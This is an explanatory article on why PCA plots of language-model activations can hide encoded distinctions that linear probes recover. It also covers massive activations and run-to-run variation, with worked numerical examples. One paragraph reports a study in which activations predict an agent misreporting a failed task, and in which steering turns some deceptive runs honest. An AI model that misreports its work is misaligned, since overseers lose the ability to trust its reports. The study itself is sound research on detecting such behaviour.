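# Why looking at PCA plots of neural network activations misses encoded structure, and what differences between training runs imply

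## What a PCA plot shows and what a random seed changes

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a large set of measurements varies most. Researchers apply it to a neural network's activations, the vectors of numbers that a layer produces for each input, and plot the result in two or three dimensions. They colour the points by a label, such as whether a statement is true or false, and judge by eye whether the colours separate. The plot can miss information that the network holds, and it can show meaningless patterns. It can also change when someone retrains the same network from a different random starting point.

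In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) makes its wrong answers easier to distinguish from its right ones. One of their figures compares PCA plots of the original models with plots of versions they fine-tuned by three methods. They saw no clearer separation between correct and incorrect answers after fine-tuning, and in some cases they saw less, but they warned readers not to rely on this. The plot for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models, shows only two of 3,072 directions, and classes that overlap in those two may still be separate in the rest.

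Their claim rests on a classifier that takes all 3,072 numbers as input. Its results were mixed. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For Llama 3.2 3B, one fine-tuning method raised the score from 0.81 to 0.86 on one set of trivia questions and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.72 on another set of questions.

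Other papers rely more on PCA plots. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) takes visible separation in the plots as support for the validity of a direction that distinguishes listening from speaking in a voice model. By contrast, *Representations in Motion* (2026) shows PCA plots for every layer of a Llama model "only for visualization" and makes all its measurements in the full space.

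### Activations as points

Each activation vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) examined models including Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and Qwen2.5 7B, whose vectors have 3,584. A language model produces one vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers have to decide how to represent an input as a single vector. Aiersilan used the last token of the answer, and Hu and colleagues used the second-to-last. Averaging over the whole response is also common. Researchers make these choices before running PCA, and the choices affect the plot.

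The simplest reason to project activations onto a page is that nobody can look at 4,096 dimensions. A PCA plot also needs no hypothesis. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three language models play 275 characters, averaged the activations for each character, and ran PCA on the averages. PC1, the first component, ran from ghosts, bards and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the models' default assistant character close to the second end. They had not specified this axis in the calculation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, looked for them in two smaller open models, PC1 of the emotion vectors correlated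 with how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion was. The peak correlations were 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 reported for Claude.

### How PCA works

Suppose there are n activation vectors x₁, …, xₙ, each with d numbers. The calculation has five steps.

1. Centre the data: compute the average vector x̄ and subtract it from every point.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. This is a d-by-d table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. For 3,072 dimensions it has about 9.4 million entries.
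3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions v, all at right angles to one another, for which Cv = λv. The number λ, the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the data along v.
4. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue. The one with the largest is PC1, the next PC2, and so on.
5. Project: the coordinate of point i on component k is vₖ · (xᵢ − x̄). A two-dimensional plot uses the coordinates on PC1 and PC2 and drops the others.

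The variance share of a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Four invented inputs to a network with three-dimensional activations are enough to show all of this.

| Input | Activation | After centring | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 12, 7) | (5, 5, 3) | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| B | (1, 2, 7) | (−5, −5, 3) | −7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| C | (10, 3, 1) | (4, −4, −3) | 0 | 5.66 | −3 |
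| D | (2, 11, 1) | (−4, 4, −3) | 0 | −5.66 | −3 |

The average is (6, 7, 4). The first two coordinates each have variance 20.5, and their covariance is 4.5. The third has variance 9 and no covariance with either. The eigenvectors are therefore (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), with eigenvalues 25, 16 and 9. These sum to 50, so the components account for 50%, 32% and 18% of the variance, and a plot of the first two keeps 82%. In that plot the points form a cross, with A and B at the ends of the horizontal arm and C and D at the ends of the vertical one.

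None of the five steps uses the labels, which only determine how the dots are coloured afterwards, so PCA gives the same output however the statements are labelled. If A and B are true statements and C and D are false, the third coordinate separates the classes perfectly (7 versus 1). No straight line through the cross can separate them, because the plot omits that coordinate, the only direction that distinguishes the classes. If A and D are the true statements instead, a diagonal line separates the same four dots.

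Aiersilan reports "clear class separation" in PCA plots of true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, in both Llama and Qwen, and reasons that because PCA is a linear projection, it mirrors what a linear classifier picks up. If a straight line separates two classes in the plot, a linear classifier can indeed separate the same points in the full space. But an overlapping plot doesn't show that a linear classifier would fail, because the classifier can use any of the 4,096 dimensions and chooses its direction using the labels, whereas PCA chooses directions by variance alone.

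Unlike PCA, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the labels to find directions that separate the given classes, so the method itself may produce the separation. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), a study of reasoning steps such as extraction and decomposition, used LDA and then repeated the analysis with PCA alone to check for this. The steps remained distinguishable on unseen data, with an average AUROC between 0.85 and 0.91 from eight components, which is still too many to plot, and between 0.87 and 0.94 from 128.

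PCA returns the same components each time it is run on the same data. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (Hoyt and Owen, 2021) points out that this distinguishes it from t-SNE, a popular nonlinear plotting method that uses randomness. New points can also be added to existing PCA axes without moving the old ones. The sign of a component is arbitrary, though, so a plot and its mirror image are the same result.

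The components also depend on how the data is prepared. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) rescaled every coordinate to the same variance before running PCA, which generally gives different components from centring alone. The share of variance the components explain depends on the dataset. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to cover 70% of the variance among their character averages. The components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations across ordinary chat responses.

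### Linear probes, and what "encoded" means

Hu and colleagues used a linear probe as their classifier. A researcher trains a linear probe by fitting a weight vector w and an offset b to activations with known labels, so that the sign of w · x + b predicts the label of activation x. The probe's held-out accuracy is the fraction of labels it predicts correctly on activations not used in the fitting.

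Probes need to be tested on held-out data. Aiersilan had up to 400 items per dataset and used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. With about 280 training points in 4,096 dimensions, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are assigned at random, so only accuracy on the test items is informative. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the probe classified 82.5% of them correctly. With about 80 test items, the standard error is about four percentage points, so this is far above chance but not a precise figure. When PCA comes before a classifier, its components should also be computed without the test data. Harley and colleagues and *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* computed theirs on training data only, then applied them unchanged to the test data.

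A label is encoded in a layer if a specified kind of decoder can recover it from the activations on unseen data. The kind must be specified because the result can depend on it. In the early layers of an image classifier, Harley and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples, got worse when given more than about 100 components, while a linear classifier kept improving. Hu and colleagues say that their probes test only linear separability, and leave open whether a more flexible classifier would find more.

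Activations can encode distinctions that are not visible in a plot. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) examined how seven language models represent text labelled with 28 emotions. In every model, a clustering algorithm that did not use the labels found its sharpest grouping at two clusters, yet linear probes still recovered much of the finer distinction between emotions. A reader looking for 28 separate clouds would have wrongly concluded that the models had lost it.

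A probe may detect information that later layers ignore, so researchers change the activations to test whether the network uses it. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would later misreport a failed task, but they note that prediction alone does not show that the representations matter for behaviour. They therefore added a vector to the activations while the model worked, pointing from the average deceptive run towards the average honest one. This turned 56% of the selected deceptive runs into honest ones. The result is good evidence that the direction can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model relies on it without intervention, because pushing activations along many directions will change a model's behaviour if the push is large enough.

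### What a seed fixes

A neural network's weights start at random values, and its training examples arrive in shuffled order. Many training procedures also use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step. A pseudorandom generator makes these choices, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The recipe is everything else that defines the training procedure: the architecture, the dataset, the code, and settings such as the learning rate. Run-to-run variation is the difference between models trained with the same recipe but different seeds.

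van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, provide a clean example. They took five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and trained each nine more times with the original data, code and settings, changing only the seeds. Even here "data order" is slightly loose. Their code shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed produces sequences that no other run contains.

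The random seed controls different things in different studies, and not always what the researchers intended. For the extra runs in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), each new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the seed controls both in one set of experiments and only the initial weights in the others. The training code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) used the seed for the initial weights and dropout but not for shuffling the data, so all three runs in each group trained on the data in the same order. The paper therefore describes its reported spread as a lower bound.

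*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order, separately and together, with five runs of a 300-million-parameter model for each arrangement. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so these differences are too small to establish which source of chance matters more. Either source alone seems to produce most of the variation in loss.

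Two training runs can produce different models even when they share the same initial weights and data order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) checked a set of PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ from the original Pythia 160M only in their initial weights, and found that they had the same initial weights as well as the same data order. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models trained with a different data order, so something other than these two seeded choices must have differed. The size of such differences in the weights or the loss does not by itself show how they affect a PCA plot.

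### Classes and conditions

The figure from Hu and colleagues contains two comparisons. Each plot compares correct answers with incorrect ones, which are two classes, or labelled groups of inputs to one model. The set of plots also compares the original model with its fine-tuned versions. These differ in condition, meaning the way of training that yields each model.

A couple of thousand test answers can show fairly well whether a particular model encodes correctness. Testing whether fine-tuning strengthens that encoding requires several fine-tuned models, because two thousand answers from one model are still a sample of one training run. Hu and colleagues give a single probe score for each combination of model, dataset and training method, so readers cannot compare the rise from 0.81 to 0.86 with the variation between runs. Fewer choices would contribute to that variation in fine-tuning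 than in training from scratch, because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights.

PC1 in one model need not correspond to PC1 in another, which makes plots harder to compare across models. Lu and colleagues could not compare the directions themselves, since different models have different activation spaces, so they compared the characters' positions along each component. Positions along PC1 had correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models, but PC3 in Gemma 2 27B was almost unrelated to PC3 in the other two. They recommend that anyone repeating the work compute the assistant direction as a difference of averages, because PC1 may not be that direction in another model.

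## Why a clearly encoded class can be invisible in the first components

In the example with four invented inputs, the only coordinate that separated true statements from false ones had the smallest variance, so the plot omitted it. The same thing can happen with thousands of inputs, because PCA orders directions by variance, while the accuracy of a linear probe depends on how well the classes separate along some direction.

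### Variance and separation

Suppose two classes of equal size have means a distance δ apart, and let u be the unit direction from one mean to the other. Within each class, the activations have standard deviation σ along u. The separation is d′ = δ/σ.

The overall mean lies halfway between the class means, so a point's deviation from it has two parts: the point's deviation from its own class mean, and a shift of δ/2 in one direction or the other. These parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

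variance along u = σ² + δ²/4

To classify points by their position along u, the natural rule is to cut halfway between the means. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, no other rule does better. It misclassifies a point only when the point strays more than δ/2 from its own mean towards the other one, so

accuracy along u = Φ(δ/2σ) = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Under the same assumptions the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

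Doubling both δ and σ quadruples the variance and leaves the accuracy unchanged. And if σ stays fixed while the classes move apart, the accuracy soon stops improving but the variance keeps growing with the square of the distance:

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC | Variance along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.61 | 1.04σ² |
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 1.25σ² |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 2σ² |
| 4 | 98% | 0.998 | 5σ² |
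| 45 | 100% | 1 | 507σ² |

The formulas fit at least one real case well. Aiersilan's probe for Llama on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.914, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 and a predicted accuracy of 83%. The measured accuracy was 82.5%.

Now suppose that d′ is 4, and that PC1 and PC2 are perpendicular to u and each have a variance of 500σ². In language models, a few extremely large activation values or a simple feature of the text can produce variance this large. Both classes then have the same centre in the plot, and if they also have the same spread, their clouds coincide. A probe that uses u still classifies about 98% of the points correctly. u would displace PC2 from the plot only if the variance along u exceeded 500σ², which requires class means about 45 standard deviations apart, although separation beyond about six standard deviations barely improves a classifier's accuracy.

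The components of real data are rarely exactly perpendicular to u, but a small deviation barely separates the classes. If PC1 is at 84 degrees to u, the class means are 0.4σ apart along PC1, where the within-class standard deviation is about 22σ, so d′ is about 0.02.

A class difference is even harder to see in the plot when the classes are unequal in size, because it adds less to the variance. If a fraction p of the points belongs to one class, the difference contributes p(1 − p)δ², which is largest when p is one half. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark that Hu and colleagues used, the models gave wrong answers less than 10% of the time. The same distance between right and wrong answers therefore contributes at most 0.09δ², little more than a third of what it would contribute in a balanced set, although the AUROC doesn't depend on the balance.

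A probe can disregard the 500σ² because it weighs each direction by its within-class spread. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of how Llama 2 models represent true and false statements, give the derivation. For normal classes with means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same within-class covariance matrix Σ, logistic regression (the usual linear probe) arrives at the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) when it has unlimited data. This amounts to rescaling the space until every direction has a within-class standard deviation of 1, and then taking the line between the class means. After the rescaling, PC1's large spread counts for no more than the spread along u. The separation along the probe's direction is

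d′² = (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

### A difference spread over many directions

Two classes can be easy to separate even if they differ only slightly along each component. Suppose the within-class variation is independent in 100 directions and the class means differ by 0.4 standard deviations in each. The formula then reduces to a sum of squares, so the 100 directions together give d′² = 100 × 0.16 = 16, or d′ = 4, and an accuracy of about 98%. Any two of them alone give d′ = √0.32 ≈ 0.57 and an accuracy of about 61%. A scatterplot of two such directions would look like a single cloud with the colours mixed.

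This example also assumes that the directions have different variances. If all 100 had the same within-class spread σ, the small differences would add up along one diagonal direction, giving it a variance of 5σ², while every direction perpendicular to it would have a variance of σ². PCA would then put the class difference first, and the plot would show it clearly.

When the variances differ enough, PC1 and PC2 lie close to the two directions with the most variance, tilted slightly towards the class difference, and leave out most of the other 98 directions. If the within-class variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/100, the best straight line through the plot classifies about 65% of the points correctly, while a probe on all 100 directions still reaches 98%. The probe needs many more labelled examples than it would for a single strong direction, because it has to learn 100 weights.

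### Variance shares in a real model

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements of several kinds and trained a linear probe for each kind on the final token's activations. At layer 25 of 32, they calculated the share of variance along each probe's direction and along the perpendicular direction with the most variance.

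| Kind of statement | Example | Probe direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.01% | 32.56% |
| Two arithmetic operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.67% | 35.95% |
| City location | Paris is in France | 17.01% | 29.25% |
| Negated location | Paris is not in Australia | 13.62% | 8.51% |
| Two locations joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.30% | 18.46% |
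| Counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France | 3.28% | 11.63% |
| Counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany | 1.12% | 42.63% |

For sums with one operation, the probe performed strongly on held-out statements, and true and false sums separated along its direction. Yet that direction accounted for only 1% of the variance, about a thirtieth as much as the perpendicular direction with the most variance. Poulis and colleagues also applied the probe unchanged to the three kinds of statement about where cities are, and its average AUROC was 0.96, so it had not merely fitted accidents of its training set.

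A direction's share of the variance does not show how well it separates the classes. Counting among five cities gave a share of 1.12%, almost the same as one-operation arithmetic, but the probe's AUROC was only 0.82. Counting among two cities gave 3.28% and an AUROC of about 1.0, though the model can solve that version without counting, by checking both cities. For sums with two operations, the probe's direction held 0.67% of the variance, and true and false sums looked intermixed even along that direction, so a PCA plot that showed them overlapping would be less misleading than one that showed the same for single-operation sums.

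These shares describe the probe's weight vector. A probe gives little weight to directions with a large within-class spread, so its vector can have a small variance share even when the class means also differ along PC1. The paper's plots use the probe's direction as one axis, so they do not show what an ordinary PCA plot of the sums would look like. An ordinary plot would probably show overlapping classes, but the 1% figure alone doesn't prove that.

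Hu and colleagues warn readers about their own plots because the first two components hold only a small fraction of the variance. But the four invented inputs show that a plot can hide a clearly encoded class even when its components hold a large fraction.

Right and wrong answers were also not far apart even in the full space. The rise in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia questions corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 1.2 to about 1.6. Even if PC1 had pointed exactly along the probe's direction, the plots would have shown two heavily overlapping clouds. Overlap is therefore expected whether or not the first components capture the class difference, and a change of this size would be hard to see either way.

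A plot and a probe score are also comparable only if they come from the same layer. Aiersilan's clearly separated plots come from the layers where the probes did best, layer 14 in Llama and layer 19 in Qwen. The paper's appendix has another set of plots, from layers Aiersilan chose using the ratio of the distance between the class means to the average spread within the classes. For six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the chosen layer was layer 0, where the classes overlap heavily. The best probes for these six had AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.998, but in much later layers.

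The overlap in these plots probably reflects a real lack of information at layer 0, so the plots are not evidence that the first components hide a nearly perfect signal. At that layer, the last token's vector is only that token's embedding, which the model has not yet combined with the rest of the sentence. It can carry information about whether an answer is true only through the choice of final word.

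### Classes with the same mean

The calculations so far assume that the class means differ, but a network can also encode a class when the means coincide. Negated statements are nearly an example. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about city locations and applied them to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

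Marks and Tegmark saw a similar reversal in early layers of Llama 2 13B and suggest that these layers represent something like how closely the city and the country are associated. For a closely associated pair such as Paris and France, "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false.

Let a be +1 if the city is in the named country and −1 if it isn't, and let n be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A statement is true exactly when a × n = 1. The four combinations sit at the corners of a square in an exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, with the true statements at two opposite corners and the false ones at the other two. If all four are equally common, the true and false statements have the same mean, at the centre of the square.

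A linear probe that had only a and n to work with would then learn nothing. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues that when the class means are equal, the best linear predictor under any of the usual convex losses, including logistic regression's, gives the same output for every input. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four groups correctly, but logistic regression does not choose it because it minimises a different quantity from the number of errors. A decoder that can multiply a by n is always right. In the real model the problem disappears by the middle layers, where the probe trained on plain statements also works well on negated ones.

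In another simple case, one class lies near the centre and the other forms a ring around it. The means coincide again, but the distance from the centre separates the classes perfectly.

A plot can reveal the ring and the XOR pattern even where a linear probe fails. In the plane of PC1 and PC2, the ring would be obvious, and the XOR pattern would appear as four clusters, with diagonally opposite clusters sharing a colour. But the plot has to include both of the dimensions involved. If it showed only a, each of the two visible clusters would contain equal numbers of true and false statements, and the network would appear not to represent truth at all.

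It is hard to know how often this matters in practice. In all twelve of Aiersilan's combinations, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less. This suggests little of the information about truth was encoded nonlinearly, although about 280 training examples may be too few for such a network to find a complicated pattern. Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out nonlinear encoding in their data, so the AUROC of 0.82 for counting among five cities may reflect a limit of either the model or the probe.

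### When the classes do show

Two classes look separate in a PCA plot only if the difference between them supplies much of the variance. The variance along u, σ² + δ²/4, must be large enough for u to lie mostly within the first two components. The class difference must also account for a large share of the variance along u, or the clouds will overlap even in a plot that includes u. That share is d′²/(4 + d′²), which is half when d′ is 2 and 80% when d′ is 4.

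Some of the city statements that Poulis and colleagues tested fit this description. For negated locations and for pairs joined by "and", the probe's direction accounted for a larger share of the variance than any direction perpendicular to it, and true and false statements formed clearly separate clusters. The model and layer were the same as for the arithmetic, but the statements were different, and so was the amount of variation from sources other than truth.

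Researchers can reduce that other variation by choosing the inputs. Marks and Tegmark built datasets of statements that varied little in anything except truth, and when they plotted activations from Llama 2 13B and 70B, the true and false statements separated in the first two components. Every statement in a set followed one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They drew the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones, so that a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

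Small changes to this design could spoil the plot. When Marks and Tegmark took the activation at the last word of the statement instead of the punctuation mark after it, they sometimes saw clusters for particular words, such as all the statements ending in "China". For statements like "x is larger than y", they used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because when the range started at one, the sizes of the numbers dominated the first components. Adding small numbers presumably makes the model no worse at representing whether seventy-one is larger than sixty-two, but it changes what the plot shows.

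So these plots are good evidence that the models represent truth linearly when little else varies, but weaker evidence of how prominent truth is in activations from ordinary text. For one figure, Marks and Tegmark computed the components from the city statements alone and then projected other datasets onto them, including varied collections of claims that they had not designed. PC1 of the city statements also separated true from false claims in those collections. Components computed from a uniform dataset can therefore show a difference in a more varied one, even when the varied dataset's own first components might reflect something else.

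In the smallest model, Llama 2 7B, the plot of number comparisons instead had clusters for surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark conclude that small models represent surface characteristics and larger ones represent more abstract ideas. Probes trained on the larger models transferred better to new kinds of statement, which supports a difference between the models. The plot by itself shows only that truth was not among the largest sources of variance in the 7B model.

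In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to tell correct solutions to mathematics problems from incorrect ones using the activations of the model that wrote them. To reduce the competing variation, they subtracted the activation at the start of the model's written reasoning from the activation at the end, at every layer. This removes some of what the two activations share because of the problem's wording. They also used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, 10,000 of each. In PCA plots of the differences, the two classes overlapped in shallow layers, began to separate in middle layers and formed compact clusters in the final ones.

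The paper supports this by plotting the distance between the class means, which generally rises with depth. This evidence is weaker than it appears because Liang and colleagues did not divide the distance by the within-class spread. Activations in language models tend to grow from layer to layer, so the distance δ can increase while d′, the distance divided by the spread, stays the same.

Their classification results are more informative. They assigned each new solution to the class with the nearer mean, averaging the distances over all layers. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method correctly classified 80.9% of the model's solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The model solved those problems 45% of the time, so labelling every solution incorrect would have scored 55%. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the method scored 81.1%, but 79.2%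 of that model's solutions were correct, so labelling every solution correct would have scored almost as well.

Some of the visible separation may come from differences in problem difficulty. Liang and colleagues drew the correct and incorrect solutions at random from a large pool, and correct solutions come more often from easy problems. A second test avoids this by comparing solutions to the same problem. They took 64 of the smaller model's solutions to each AIME 2024 problem, kept the 16 nearest to the mean of the correct class, and chose the most common answer among them. That answer was right for 70.0% of the problems, compared with 56.7% for the most common answer among all 64. With only 30 problems in the competition, the gain is four problems.

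## What the first components usually show instead

In a trained language model, the directions with the most variance often have little to do with the classes a researcher wants to compare. In many models, PC1 mainly distinguishes a few unusual tokens from the rest. Without those tokens, the leading components tend to reflect surface properties of the text or the network's simplest computation.

### Massive activations

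A few of the numbers in a language model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The massive values appeared in two of the 4,096 dimensions, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they appeared only at the first token, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also appeared at words such as "and" and "of".

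*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, so a large value stays there until another layer cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, the large values come from an early feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The block multiplies two linear projections of its input. For the affected dimensions, these projections are nearly parallel, so the output in dimension k is roughly λₖ(s · h)², where h is the token's normalised vector, s is a direction that all the affected dimensions share, and λₖ is a very large constant.

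Most tokens have almost no component along s, but the first token has a large one. It can attend only to itself, so the attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns it towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in early layers, which has a similar effect. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add values of the opposite sign, which returns the activations to normal size.

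The massive tokens also all lie in nearly the same direction from the other tokens. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the first token's vector in Qwen3 4B grows abruptly at one layer and afterwards points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

### One outlier in a small example

We can add a fifth input, E, to the four invented ones from the start. Its activation is (1006, 7, 4), the average of A to D with 1,000 added to the first coordinate. The variance of the first coordinate is now about 160,016, compared with 16.4 for the second and 7.2 for the third. PC1 is almost exactly the first coordinate and has 99.99% of the variance. PC2 is almost exactly the second coordinate.

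| Input | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −195 | 5 |
| B | −205 | −5 |
| C | −196 | −4 |
| D | −204 | 4 |
| E | 800 | 0 |

On a plot 10 centimetres wide, A to D would form a vertical line about a millimetre thick, with E alone on the far side. Suppose A and C are true and B and D are false. In the original cross, a diagonal line separated these classes. They still differ along PC1 in the new plot, but the gap between them takes up less than 1% of the axis, which is too small to see.

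The outlier matters only slightly less in a larger dataset. One token among n, at a distance D from the average of the others, adds D²(n − 1)/n² to the variance, by the formula for classes of unequal size. With 128 tokens and D equal to 100 times the typical distance of the other tokens from their average, PC1 still accounts for about 99% of the variance.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for uncentred activations. If M is the squared length of the first token's vector and R is the total squared length of the others, the best single direction accounts for at least M + αR of the total M + R, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other vectors align with the first. They tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. That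 token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the activations no longer collapsed onto one direction.

### How much of the variance PC1 takes

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured PC1's share of the variance in several models on Wikipedia text. They then left out some tokens and recomputed the components.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
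|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, nearly all of PC1's dominance came from the first position. Leaving that position out made little difference in the Pythia models and Qwen, presumably because later tokens have massive activations too. The Llama result also depends on the marker that its tokenizer normally puts at the start of a text. When Delisle and Tan turned that marker off, PC1 still explained 91% of the variance after they dropped the first position.

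PC1's share of the variance also changes sharply with depth. In Pythia 160M it was 21% at layer 1, 59% at layer 2 and 93% at layer 3, and it fell to 6% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model it stayed between about 4% and 5% throughout, so PC1's dominance comes from training. PCA plots of layers 1 and 3 could therefore look very different even if the classes were equally well separated in both.

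The information is usually still in the activations. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found that very few components accounted for 95% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. Yet on English text, linear probes for inflection, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, were around 90% accurate or better at every depth.

Plotting one late token per input leaves out the first position, but this does not always avoid the problem. In Llama 2 7B, the full stop that ends a one-sentence prompt can be a massive token. If every point in the plot is such a token, centring removes the large value's mean but not its variation across inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 141 for the largest value across 100 texts, compared with about 0.5 for ordinary values. That one dimension would contribute about 20,000 to the variance,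 while 4,096 ordinary dimensions would together contribute about 1,000. The variation is probably smaller when all the inputs follow one template.

### Words, positions and formats

Among ordinary tokens, one source of variance is which word the token is. Marks and Tegmark, for example, saw statements ending in "China" form a cluster. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language and split their activations into parts for the word, its class (comparable to noun or verb) and the particular combination of the two. The word part was the largest in networks of every width they tested. If the same holds in a real language model, a plot coloured by grammatical class could look like one mixed cloud even though the model distinguishes nouns from verbs.

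Position in the text is another source of variation. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits each activation into an overall average, a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on the text, and a remainder. The positional part is the average over many texts at a given position, minus the overall average. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) found that XLM-R, a multilingual model, represents positions along rings, spirals and curves that barely change from layer to layer. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) found a helix in GPT-2's position vectors.

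When a plot uses the last token of each input, the token's position equals the input's length. If the false statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the true ones, the two groups may separate in the plot because of length alone.

The prompt's format can also dominate the first components. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) plotted the first two components for two tasks, each written in ten formats, and all ten formats were easy to identify in both plots.

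*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows the problem most clearly, because its researchers added the distraction themselves. They gave the language model Chinchilla questions about film reviews and appended either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, so the added word carried no information about the right answer. A plot of the first three components showed both the word and the answer, but the word was more prominent. Methods that search for a model's knowledge without using labels found the word instead of the answer, and their accuracy on the real answers fell to chance, 50%.

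### Simple features take more variance

Features that are simple to compute also account for more of the variance in a network's activations than harder ones, even when the network computes both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed this with tasks they designed. In the basic experiment, a small four-layer network received 32 binary digits and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining 27 digits were noise. The two features were independent, and the network learned to output both perfectly on new inputs.

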